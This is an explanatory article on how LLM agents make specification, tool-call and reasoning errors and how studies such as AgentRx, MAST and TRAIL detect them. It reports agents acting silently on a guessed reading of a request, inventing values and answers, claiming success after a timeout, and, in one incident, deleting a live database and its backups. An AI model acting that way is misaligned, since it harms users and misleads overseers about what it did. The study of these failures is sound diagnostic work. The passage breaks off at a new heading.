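# Errors in LLM agents: specification, tool-call and reasoning failures and how each is detected

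## What is an LLM agent, and what are the three kinds of error it makes?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece. On its own it can only produce text. An LLM agent is an LLM that works on a task in a loop by calling tools, such as a calendar, a database or a web search, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Definitions vary in detail, and the developer Simon Willison (2025) reports a short one from a workshop at the AI company Anthropic, "Agents are models using tools in a loop". In another post, he adds that the tools serve a goal and the loop has a limit.

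An agent can misread what the user asked for (a specification error), call a tool wrongly (a tool-call error), or draw a wrong conclusion from correct information (a reasoning error). These may look much the same to the user, since any of them can leave the wrong entry in a calendar. But to detect each kind of error, someone has to compare the agent's work with a different source of information.

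### The agent loop

Suppose the user of a calendar agent types "Move my Friday meeting with Sam to next week" on Wednesday 2 December 2026. The model receives this request together with a list of the tools it may call. It has to work out which meeting the user means and which days count as next week, then plan to look up Friday's meetings, look up next week's, choose a free hour and move the meeting. Some agents write this reasoning out, while others go straight to the first tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In this example, the first call is for the events on Friday 4 December.

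Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a request to call a function. Other code runs the function and appends the result to the conversation. The surrounding program then sends the updated conversation to the model, which writes either another call or a final answer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, traces this cycle of reasoning, acting and observing to a 2023 design called ReAct, which still underlies most agents. The trace is the full record of a run, including its messages, calls, results and any written reasoning.

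An agent continues to interpret the request after the first step. In the example, the calendar returns two Friday meetings, one with Sam Patel at 10:00 and one with Sam Novak at 15:00. The request had looked clear, but now it could mean either meeting, so the agent has to interpret it again.

Each tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values that a call may contain. A tool for moving meetings could have the following definition, in the format of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools:

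```json
{
  "name": "move_event",
  "description": "Move a calendar event to a new time.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id": {"type": "string"},
      "start": {"type": "string", "format": "date-time"},
      "end": {"type": "string", "format": "date-time"}
    },
    "required": ["event_id", "start", "end"]
  }
}
```

A call that fits it names the tool and fills in the three fields:

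```json
{
  "name": "move_event",
  "arguments": {
    "event_id": "evt_302",
    "start": "2026-12-08T10:00:00+01:00",
    "end": "2026-12-08T11:00:00+01:00"
  }
}
```

The long strings are timestamps, each containing a date, a time of day and the offset from universal time. Google Calendar's programming interface also requires this format for any meeting with a start time, according to its reference page, *Events*. It requires the offset unless the call names a time zone separately.

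### Three standards of correctness

An agent makes a specification error when it pursues a goal that differs from what the user meant. Suppose the user asks it to move a meeting with Sam, meaning Sam Novak, and the agent moves the meeting with Sam Patel without checking. Every later step can still be correct, with a real event identifier, a well-formed timestamp and a new time that is free. Whether the agent has made a specification error depends on the user's intention, which may be partly recorded in an earlier message or a standing instruction but often exists only in the user's head.

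Silent commitment is acting on one reading of an ambiguous request without asking the user or stating the assumption. *AgentEval* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents step by step, uses the category "ambiguity failure" for cases where the agent does this and picks the wrong interpretation. If the agent had happened to pick the right Sam, it would have behaved the same way and the user would have noticed nothing. Silent commitment is easy to overlook because it only sometimes produces a specification error.

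A tool-call error is a call that breaks the tool's rules or does not express the action the agent intended. For example, an agent might write "next Tuesday" in the `start` field, where the tool needs a timestamp. A call can also match the tool's schema, which describes the inputs it accepts, and still break a rule that the schema leaves out. In Anthropic's *Tutorial*, which builds a small calendar agent, the code behind the `create_calendar_event` tool rejects any event with more than ten attendees. The schema does not mention this limit, so a call with fifteen attendees matches the schema but fails. The schema could have included that limit, but some rules cannot be written in a schema. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal to change the standard, describes a flight-booking tool that accepts only departure dates in the future. A schema can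 specify the format of a date, but it cannot compare the date with today's.

The second half of the definition covers calls that the tool accepts. A blog post, Thought Eddies' *With MCP, Dates are a Footgun*, shows a model that correctly restated the period to search, from the morning of 1 April 1994 to the night of 4 June, but then wrote a call whose numeric timestamps stood for 31 March and 3 June, both roughly a day early. The tool's rules allow those dates, so this kind of mistake can be found only by comparing the call with the intention the model had just written in the trace.

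A reasoning error is a conclusion or a choice of step that the agent's evidence and goal do not support. For example, an agent looks up Tuesday 8 December, the calendar returns an existing meeting from 14:00 to 15:00, and the agent concludes that 14:00 is free. A program can sometimes detect such errors by checking the conclusion against the evidence. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a study of failed agent runs, describes a shop assistant that looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options. The study's system generated a check that recounted the options in the tool's reply and found a different number. Wrong counts and double-booked hours are among the easiest reasoning errors to detect. When an agent decides which of four possible causes explains a server fault, there is no known answer to compare its decision with, and anyone judging it may have to redo much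 of the work.

A check can find an error only if it has access to the standard the error violates. Schema validation compares a finished call with its schema before the call runs, so it can stop "next Tuesday". Other software can block such a value while the model is still writing it. Schema validation accepts Sam Patel's event identifier because it is a string in the right field, and 14:00 on Tuesday because it is a well-formed timestamp. A program that compares the new time with the events the calendar returned would catch the clash, but it could not determine which Sam the user meant. Asking the user would settle that but would not fix the timestamp. Repeating a check does not help much if the standard is missing, because ten validators that read the same schema provide no more information about Sam than one does.

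### Mixed cases

One error can cause another. For example, an agent may misread a result and then make a bad call, which the tool rejects, and only the rejection appears in the log. A workable rule is to classify the case by the earliest step that went wrong, because blaming the last visible error "confuses detection with cause" (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

Researchers use versions of the same rule to find where a failure began in a trace. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines a decisive error as a step that, if corrected, would have made the failed run succeed, and counts the earliest one if there are several. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) tests each step by checking whether it received valid inputs and still gave a wrong output. If so, the error began there; otherwise the search moves to earlier steps. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gives priority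 to the first step at which the agent had enough information to proceed correctly. The agent in the example of the two Sams met that condition. It did not know which one the user meant, but it knew there were two, and asking was a correct way to proceed. The error therefore lies in the agent's choice, not in the user's short sentence.

Three cases that are easy to misfile show how the rule works.

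The first is an invented value for a missing argument. A user asks for a meeting with Sam Novak on Tuesday but gives no time, the tool requires one, and the agent fills in 09:00. This is a specification error, because the agent decided something the user should have decided before it made the call. The invented value appears in the call, but the call fits the schema and expresses exactly what the agent had decided to do. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, tests on NoisyToolBench, a benchmark of unclear instructions, showed that models in general tend to make up plausible values instead of asking. If the user had asked for 11:00 and the agent had repeated that correctly in its plan but written 09:00 in the call, it would be a tool-call error, because the call would be the first thing that went wrong.

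Another example is a query to a database column that does not exist. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) includes a sample tool called `execute_sql`, whose schema accepts any string as the query. The tool's schema does not specify which columns exist, so the call passes validation and the database returns an error. If the agent guessed the column name without looking at the table's layout, the call is the first wrong step, and this is a tool-call error. An event identifier that the agent makes up instead of looking up is also a tool-call error. If the agent had the list of columns and wrongly concluded that `created` held the date of a customer's last order, it has made a reasoning error, whether or not the query then runs.

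The misread tool result is the simplest of the three. The agent mistakes the busy hour on Tuesday for a free one and sends a well-formed request to move the meeting there. Some calendars would reject the clash and others would accept it without warning. Either way, this is a reasoning error because the agent's first mistake was misreading the result, which a better schema would not have prevented.

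The rule has limits. An agent can choose the wrong Sam and also misread the free hour, so correcting only one of these mistakes still leaves a bad result. For such runs, *FALAT* (2026) looks for the smallest set of steps whose correction would produce the right outcome. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failed run can have several valid explanations, because a task often allows more than one correct strategy. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), expert annotators working independently reached an agreement of 0.64 on the step where a failure began, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This disagreement makes it hard to assign blame for a run, but it matters less for choosing a check, since two defensible answers usually mean that either of two checks would have helped.

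### Errors, failed tasks and outages

An agent can make an error at one step and still complete the task, or fail the task without making an error. For example, an agent that sends "next Tuesday", reads the tool's error message about the date format and then sends a proper timestamp has made an error but completed the task. Barke and colleagues therefore use the term critical failure only for the first error in a run that the agent does not recover from. An earlier dataset had marked one step of a run as the point of failure, but the agents recovered from it by handing the work from a web-browsing agent to one that reads files. The run failed only later, when an agent invented a file path. In a failed run, the earliest-step rule therefore has to skip errors that the agent repaired.

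A task can also fail although the agent did nothing wrong. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, compared runs on the live web with runs on saved copies of the same pages. One question required the name of a school's current headmaster. On the live web the school's site repeatedly blocked the agent's requests, and the agent used up its 20 steps without a definite answer. With the saved pages it answered correctly in eight. On another question, a search result showed an out-of-date ranking of China's richest people and the agent repeated the name at the top. The benchmark marked the answer wrong, yet it followed from the evidence the agent had. (One could fault the agent for not checking the date of the ranking, and that would be a reasoning error, though a milder one than the score suggests.)

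An outage is a failure of the tool itself, such as when the calendar's server is down or takes too long to reply. The agent's call may have been correct. Outages are easy to confuse with tool-call errors because both return error messages, and the labels on those messages don't always distinguish them. In the Model Context Protocol, a badly formatted date and a failure of the service behind the tool both produce a tool result with the flag `isError: true`. Diagnostic software can confuse them too. Barke and colleagues describe a database query that failed because of a problem with the service's address. Most of the evidence their system collected was about whether the agent had chosen the right query and group of servers, which pointed to the wrong type of failure.

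The software between the model and the tool can also cause errors. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and found that wrong time values typically came from faulty date conversion in the code. If such code shifts a correct timestamp by an hour, the meeting is booked for the wrong time even though the model's call was right. To tell this apart from a tool-call error, an investigator needs both the call the model wrote and the call the tool received.

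An outage can still lead to an error by the agent. For example, the request to move Sam Novak's meeting might time out, and the agent might then tell the user that the meeting is now on Tuesday. The timeout is the tool's failure, but the agent's report is a reasoning error because nothing in the trace supports it.

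## Which errors make agents fail, and can they be identified from the record of a run?

Several research groups have collected failed runs, read the traces and sorted the errors into categories. Their counts give some idea of which errors make agents fail, and they have also tested how much of the diagnosis a program can do from the trace alone. Comparing their results takes care because the groups use the same words for different things. In one influential list, "specification" includes disobeying a clear instruction, and in another, "reasoning" includes badly formatted tool calls.

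### How the published categories fit the three kinds

AgentRx, the study by Barke and colleagues, has nine categories, six of which fit the three kinds fairly well. Two are specification errors. In "intent–plan misalignment", the agent misunderstands the user's goal or constraints. In "under-specified user intent", it needs a fact that appears nowhere in the trace, such as an address, and fails because it goes ahead without the fact or doesn't ask for it. Three are reasoning errors: misreading a tool's output, inventing information, and departing from the plan or policy despite having the right goal and all the information needed. The sixth, "invalid invocation", is a tool-call error.

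That last category covers only calls that break the tool's rules, and its checklist includes checking whether the tool explicitly reported an error. A call that the tool accepts but that does something other than what the agent intended, like the search for dates a day too early, has no category of its own. The remaining three categories are a request for which no tool exists, a block by a safety policy or a website, and an outage. An agent can run into any of these without making an error.

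The best-known list of agent failures is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025), which covers systems in which several agents share a task. Six experts read about 150 traces and identified 14 failure modes. Three annotators then refined the definitions on 15 traces until their agreement, corrected for chance, reached 0.88. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full set of 1,642 traces, and its agreement with the human experts was 0.77.

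MAST groups its modes into three categories. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, reports that in the current revision "system design issues" make up 44.2% of failures, "inter-agent misalignment" 32.3% and "task verification" 23.5%. Albayaydh and colleagues quote older figures, in which the first category was called "specification" issues and made up about 42% of failures. The newer name is more accurate, because the category consists of repeated steps (15.7% of all failures), not noticing that the task is finished (12.4%), failing to follow the task's requirements (11.8%), losing earlier context (2.8%) and stepping outside an assigned role (1.5%). An agent can fail in these ways even when it understands the request. If it knows what the user wants and disobeys a clear instruction, it has made a reasoning error, since its step does not fit its goal. MAST's closest match to silent commitment is "fail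 to ask for clarification", which belongs to the inter-agent category.

Many of the other modes concern coordination, which the three kinds do not cover well. In one MAST trace, an agent that operated a phone had information about the required format of the login name but did not pass it on. The supervising agent did not request it, and the logins kept failing. The problem was the communication between the agents, although it could also be classed as two reasoning errors, and the remedy may be a change to the system. In ChatDev, a set of agents that play the staff of a software company, the product chief could end a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say raised task success by 9.4%.

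Agent teams have more coordination problems when each agent keeps private records. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures in such teams, including several that MAST does not cover, such as agents never discovering a useful capability that another agent has. MAST also has no label for a rejected tool call or an outage. When Barke and colleagues ran AgentRx on 1,022 MAST traces, 7.6% received a label that MAST lacks.

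*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset that marks 841 errors in 148 traces from single agents and teams. Its "reasoning" group contains formatting errors, choosing the wrong tool, misreading a tool's output and misunderstanding the task, so it includes specification, tool-call and reasoning errors. Its "system execution" group is mostly outages and faulty configuration, such as missing passwords, rate limits and timeouts. Its "planning and coordination" group covers losing context, repeating calls needlessly and drifting from the goal, which are mainly reasoning errors when a single agent makes them.

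In their synthesis, Albayaydh and colleagues merged more than sixty named failure categories into six clusters. The tool invocation cluster corresponds roughly to tool-call errors. Planning failures and declining performance on long tasks are mostly reasoning errors. Coordination and benchmark validity each have their own cluster, though benchmark validity concerns problems with the scoring rather than the agent.

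The remaining cluster, safety, combines two different cases. An agent that acts on an unwarranted assumption about an unclear request has made a specification error. An agent that obeys malicious instructions planted in a web page also pursues a goal the user never had, but the request may have been clear, and asking the user to clarify it would not have helped. The synthesis is a narrative review by one team, which acknowledges that others might draw the boundaries elsewhere. In *TRACE*, for example, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues sort failures in about 10,000 runs by whether the agent went wrong in planning and acting, in monitoring its progress or in evaluating the outcome.

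### What caused 170 failed runs

AgentRx is the most useful of these studies for comparing the three kinds of error because it assigns each failed run a single cause. Barke and colleagues took 39 runs from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a shop's customers, played by a language model. They took another 42 from Flash, a system that diagnoses recurring incidents in cloud services by following a troubleshooting guide, and 44 from Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks. They sampled the last 45 from MAST and from Who&When, the dataset released with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*.

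The annotators first marked every failure in a run, including those that the agent later repaired, and wrote a short description of each. They then identified the critical failure, the first one that the agent did not repair. The nine categories came from the descriptions of the τ-bench, Flash and Magentic-One runs. The team fixed the definitions before labelling the last 45 runs, to test whether they worked on runs that had not been used to develop them. Three annotators independently labelled 30 runs from the first three settings, and their agreement averaged 0.89. The work took 62.5 hours.

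The table gives the share of runs in each setting that failed for each reason.

| Critical failure | Kind of error | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | MAST and Who&When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread tool output | Reasoning | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Departure from instructions or plan | Reasoning | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Invented information | Mostly reasoning | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 17.8% |
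| Under-specified intent | Specification | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Misunderstood intent | Specification | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Invalid call | Tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |
| No tool for the request | None of the three | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Blocked by a policy or website | None of the three | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | 2.2% |
| Outage | None of the three | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 0% |

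Invalid calls caused none of the failures in three settings and 2.2% in the fourth, which is a single run. Converted from percentages back into runs, the table shows about 110 failures from reasoning errors, 34 from specification errors and 24 from causes outside the three kinds. (The last column accounts for only 44 of its 45 runs.)

These totals depend on how many runs came from each setting, and the settings differ a lot. Specification errors caused nearly half of the failures in τ-bench and 9% of those in Magentic-One, probably because a τ-bench task is a conversation in which the customer can leave something out and the agent can ask about it, while Magentic-One mostly works from a written question that is meant to be complete. For someone building a booking assistant, the τ-bench column is probably more useful than the totals. Misread tool output is the only category that caused at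 least a fifth of the failures in every setting, ranging from 20.5% to 34.1%.

The percentages come from older agents and may differ for agents built on the models of late 2026. GPT-4o produced the τ-bench runs, and most of MAST's traces come from GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Flash and Magentic-One both date from 2024.

### Errors that agents recover from

AgentRx reports almost no invalid calls partly because it counts only errors the agent did not recover from. An agent can usually repair a rejected call using the tool's error message, as in the "next Tuesday" example, but an agent that mistakes a busy hour for a free one may never see evidence of the mistake. Even if both errors were equally common at first, the count would include few rejected calls and many misreadings. The annotators marked 295 failures in the 44 Magentic-One runs, and only one per run could be the critical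 failure.

Counting errors step by step avoids this problem. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that look for obscure facts on the web or write long research reports. It distinguishes system errors, which occur in tool calls, searches and page loads, from task errors such as giving up too early.

To detect system errors, a rule-based parser extracts each tool call and the reasoning before it, and GPT-5 judges whether the call matches the agent's stated intention. A keyword search also finds pages that blocked the agent. Task errors have no fixed form, so GPT-5 reads the log and chooses from a list of error types that people compiled from sample traces.

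An agent built on the open model MiroThinker-30B took 19,574 steps across four benchmarks. Before any recovery, only 120 steps (about 0.6%) had a call that the parser could not read or arguments that were missing or invalid. In another 647 steps, the agent named a tool that did not exist. More often, in 2,597 steps (13%), it used a tool for the wrong purpose, for example by typing a web address into a text search when it needed to open the page. The search engine accepts the address as text, so the call looks valid in the log.

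Many of these errors did not prevent a correct answer. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, 72% of the steps contained a system error, yet the agent answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, where the facts are harder to find, 25% of the steps contained a system error, but only 17% of the answers were correct.

Task errors followed the results much more closely. On BrowseComp, GPT-5 found no task error in 17 of MiroThinker's 100 runs, the same number as the agent got right. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that their categories are valid. It could also mean that a judge that can tell an answer is wrong will find some error to explain it. The match was looser on another benchmark, XBench-DS, for an agent built on GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 found a task error in 81 of 100 runs, usually that the agent stopped too early, although 41 of the answers were correct.

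Debates between language models show a similar pattern. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both groups, and errors in using tools or evidence occurred in 38% of the failed debates and 39% of the successful ones. Failures to correct a mistake occurred in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones. Part of this last gap follows from how failure is defined, since a group that corrects its mistakes is unlikely to finish with a wrong answer. The equal rates of reasoning errors are more informative, because they mean that counting such errors would not have identified the failed debates.

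The same caution applies to MAST's percentages. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs in which agents based on Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B investigated faults in computer systems. Repeating a step is the most frequent system design issue in MAST, but it appeared in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. Repetition can be reasonable in this kind of work, since an engineer may well query the same measurement several times to see whether a service has stabilised.

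*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which reports on the same three models, found step repetition in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Incorrect verification, where the agent checks its result badly and accepts it, was a much better indicator of failure, appearing in 66% of that model's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones.

AgentRx has only a single invalid call, but Sebin and colleagues also report a mismatch between reasoning and action in 92% of Kimi-K2's failed runs. The agent often identified the right next step and then ran a redundant or irrelevant command. This fits the definition of a tool-call error, but no schema would catch it and AgentRx has no category for it. Successful runs contain such mismatches too, so they do not always cause failure. The AgentRx table shows that calls rejected by the tool were almost never the final cause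 of failure, but not that tool-call errors as a whole hardly matter.

### Diagnosing a failed run automatically

The AgentRx annotators took 20 to 24 minutes on average to read a trace by hand, so Barke and colleagues built a program to automate the work. The program first converts the log into a common format. A language model then writes constraints, which are conditions that a correct run should meet. Some apply to the whole run and come from the tools' schemas and any policy document, such as a shop's refund rules. The model adds others at each step, based on the task and what has happened so far.

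Each constraint has a guard, which determines whether the constraint applies at a given step, and an assertion, which the step either satisfies or violates. For the calendar agent, the guard might be "this step calls `move_event`" and the assertion "the new time does not overlap any event the calendar has returned". If the guard is false, the program skips the constraint. Otherwise, it checks the assertion. Ordinary code handles the assertions it can, for example those that compare two numbers, and a language model checks the others.

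The program logs each violation with the step where it occurred, the constraint violated and the evidence. A model acting as judge receives the task, the trace, this log and a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each category, then identifies the critical step and its category. The judge may disregard a violation if the context shows that it did not matter.

The next table compares the best version of AgentRx, using GPT-5, with a GPT-5 judge that is given only the trace and the list of categories. A predicted step counts as correct only if it is exactly the step the annotators chose.

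| Setting | Median steps in a run | Right step, judge alone | Right step, AgentRx | Right category, judge alone | Right category, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 30.8% | 47.0% |
| Flash | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 58.7% | 65.9% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 46.2% |
| MAST and Who&When | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 59.3% |

The improvement is clear in τ-bench and in the MAST and Who&When sample, though it is slightly overstated because the best version of the method differs from one cell to the next. On Flash, the checklist without any log of violations was best at finding the step, but a run with three steps leaves little room for error. When the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced GPT-5, the log raised category accuracy by six to nine points on Flash and τ-bench and made little consistent difference elsewhere. A diagnosis costs about $0.18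 with the cheaper version, which writes all its constraints at once, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

Results differed widely between categories, which the averages don't show. For τ-bench, Barke and colleagues compared a judge that had only the checklist with one that also had the log, and ran each three times. With the log, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 100% on misread tool output and from 5.6% to 61.1% on misunderstood intent. On under-specified intent, the largest category with 13 of the 39 runs, accuracy was 0% with or without the log.

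The contrast between the two specification categories suggests why. If a customer asks to exchange an item and the agent plans a refund, the request and the plan are both in the trace, and a constraint can compare them. If the customer never says which size to send and the agent picks one, the call fits the schema and contradicts nothing in the conversation. A program that looks for violations may then have nothing to record. The information is not entirely out of reach, since human annotators did recognise these cases, and one of the checklist's questions is whether some necessary fact is missing. The judge had that question and still chose other labels. (Accuracy was also 0% for invented information and for requests that no tool could fulfil, but those categories contained only one and two runs.)

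The log can also make the wrong step look like the cause of a failure. In a Magentic-One trace, the orchestrator (the agent that directs the others) wrongly treated a PDF as downloaded and planned its next steps on that basis. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked a request, and the orchestrator gave an unsupported answer. The block was a real event and easy to detect, so the judge attributed the failure to it rather than to the earlier error about the PDF.

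Generated rules also raise false alarms, which do more damage when a program acts on them directly. Elina tested fixed rules, with no model as judge, at the points where one agent hands its work to the next. In a demonstration, such a rule stops an invoice with a 40% discount because the contract allows only 10%. In the main experiment, the checks halted 94 runs, and manual review found that 35 of these halts (37%) were false alarms caused by defects in the checking software. If each false alarm counts as failed work, the checks made results worse in four of the six workflows.

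### Finding errors in long traces

AgentRx looks for one critical failure in a run known to have failed. TRAIL sets the broader task of finding every error in a trace and naming its type. Its traces come from agents built on o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working on GAIA questions and on software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark. For the software tasks, Deshpande and colleagues added constraints such as limits on output length to provoke more errors, so TRAIL is a poor guide to how often errors occur naturally. In May 2025, the best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on getting both the location and the type of an error right.

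Later models did not do much better when they read the whole trace at once. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, tested GPT-5.4 this way, and it scored 14.6% on the GAIA traces and 1.4% on the SWE-bench traces. Some traces, including 23% of those from SWE-bench, did not fit into the model's input. The same model scored 61.6% and 63.8% in their framework, which judges each model call and tool call separately and then adds a few judgements about the whole run.

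In one of their examples, an agent had to find two airflow measurements in a YouTube video. It repeatedly called the page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments, never found the measurements and finally made up an answer, "1325, 1250". The checks on individual calls found the invalid arguments and the made-up answer, but only the judgements about the whole run recorded that none of the searches had produced relevant evidence. The judge was not entirely reliable, since it gave the final answer a low score but described the made-up numbers as correct in its written explanation.

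These results need some discounting because Deepchecks, the company that built the framework, also ran the test. In addition, the score is the share of reported errors that match a human label, so missed errors don't lower it. The F1 score for error types does count missed errors, but it ignores where they occurred. On that measure, the framework scored 0.547 and 0.698 (out of 1), while GPT-5.4 on its own scored 0.434 and 0.504. Splitting up the trace therefore seems to help a great deal with locating errors but only moderately with recognising their type.

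Madvil and colleagues also found problems in TRAIL's human labels. When an agent repeatedly made the same kind of malformed call to the scrolling tool, the annotators sometimes placed the error in the model's output and sometimes in the tool's response. The categories "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance" have nearly the same definition, and one trace has both labels for the same behaviour. An evaluator could therefore lose points on such cases even if its diagnosis is correct.

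*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentScope, a program that looks for the single step that caused a failure. AgentScope turns a trace into a graph of steps, each with a summary of its purpose, reasoning and action. It runs a separate check for each of ten failure types and keeps every candidate it finds. A model then chooses the candidate that best explains the bad outcome.

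On a new dataset, AgentErrata, AgentScope found the exact step of the error in 28% to 35% of runs, depending on the model, while a judge that read the trace in a single pass found it in 1% to 4%. The comparison favours AgentScope, because the same team made AgentErrata by inserting errors of those ten types into successful runs. On the Who&When runs from hand-built agent systems, AgentScope found the step in 22% to 26% of cases. With GPT-5.1 and no reference answer, a simpler judge that goes through the trace step by step found it in 24%, against 22% for AgentScope.

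Some of AgentScope's apparent misses on Who&When occur because its criterion for selecting a step differs from the annotators'. According to Bi and colleagues, the annotators generally marked the first mistake, while AgentScope selects the step that did most to determine the outcome. With GPT-5.1, it often chose a later step in the same chain of events, such as the one where the agent checked its answer badly or submitted it. Which step is more useful depends on whether the goal is to prevent the first mistake or to stop a bad answer from being submitted.

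## Why do agents act on a wrong reading of a request without saying so?

An agent that has misread a request often gets no sign of its mistake. The request has several possible readings, the agent picks a likely one, and every later tool call succeeds. This explains many cases, but agents also continue after reading a tool result that should have stopped them. Many of the remaining cases probably occur because training rewards finishing tasks more than asking questions when they are needed, although the evidence for this is mostly indirect.

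### Missing, ambiguous and contradictory information

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its wording and the available context together do not determine which actions the user wants. Whether a request is underspecified therefore depends on the setting. For example, "Move my meeting with Sam" is clear enough if the calendar contains only one Sam.

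*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh et al., 2026) distinguishes three types of gap. Information is missing when the task needs a value that appears nowhere, as when a database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. A request is ambiguous when it has several valid interpretations, for example because people disagree about which countries belong to the Middle East. Information is contradictory when two instructions cannot both be satisfied, as when a question about schools in northern California names schools in the south.

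If a user asks the calendar agent to book a meeting but gives no time, the request is missing information, and the user has to supply the time. A request to move the meeting with Sam is ambiguous if there are two Sams, and the user has to say which one they mean. An instruction to keep Fridays free contradicts a request to book something on Friday, and the user has to decide which takes priority.

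People often leave out what seems obvious to them, even if the assistant could reasonably interpret the request in several ways (*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, 2026). Sometimes they leave out a detail because they don't know it, such as a technical term they haven't learned yet. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and found 176 cases in which the researcher later rewrote a question with more information. The original question lacked a limit such as a period or place in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

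### How the mistake stays hidden

In the earlier example, where the agent moves Sam Patel's meeting but the user meant Sam Novak, the agent may have picked Sam Patel only because that meeting came first in the search results. Once the calendar confirms the change, the agent books a room for the new time and emails Sam Patel. All three actions in the trace fit the choice of Sam Patel, but the agent took them only because it had made that choice. Its final report, "I've moved your meeting with Sam to Tuesday at 10:00," is true but doesn't reveal the mistake.

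A wrong reading triggers no error message because none of the checks along the way tests whether the work matches what the user meant. If the agent reviews its work at the end, it compares the result with its own reading of the request, so the review repeats the mistake.

Wen and colleagues measured this effect in deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They took questions from three benchmarks, removed details or replaced technical terms with vaguer words, and graded the answers against the original questions. Without the scope or the technical terms, the answers met significantly fewer of the original requirements for most agents and benchmarks. But in the two agents whose citations they could check, the share of cited documents that supported the claims did not change significantly, even when they removed all the question's details. Checking only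 the citations would therefore not have revealed that the report answered a different question.

The agents in that study most often answered without any sign of having noticed the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued. In three of four conditions, those answers lost more quality than answers where the agent noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents tend to notice the more serious gaps, where any assumption is likely to be wrong. Stating an assumption also lets the user correct it, a benefit the grading didn't measure.

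Acting on a wrong reading has worse consequences when the agent changes something. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 69 routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or restarting a service. Each instruction had 32 versions, from fully explicit to very vague, while the environment stayed the same. When the instruction named a unique target, 9.6% of the runs in which the agent acted affected a wrong object. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one" when several objects fitted, the share was 75.1%. The agents still acted in 36% to 81% of the runs with the vaguest targets, depending on the model and the software around it.

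The agents were hardly more careful when a mistake would do more damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs where the instruction placed the job on a contained system and in 64.0% of runs where the system was shared or live. Ji and colleagues had turned off human confirmation of each action, so these figures describe fully autonomous agents. The models tested included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

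Models do not reliably revise an early choice when they get new information. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later says how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt. Across 15 models and six types of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once. The models filled gaps with early assumptions, proposed full solutions too soon, and then relied on those solutions even after the user supplied the missing facts. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may recover better. The problem is probably harder for an agent, because it may already have sent an email or deleted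 a file by the time the user corrects it.

Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a task for the staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing. The agent deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that depended on them. Ji and colleagues attribute this to an instruction that did not enforce the limit to staging. But if the agent knew that the user meant only the staging copy, this was not a specification error, because its goal was right and the error was in its reasoning or its tool call.

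### Testing whether agents ask

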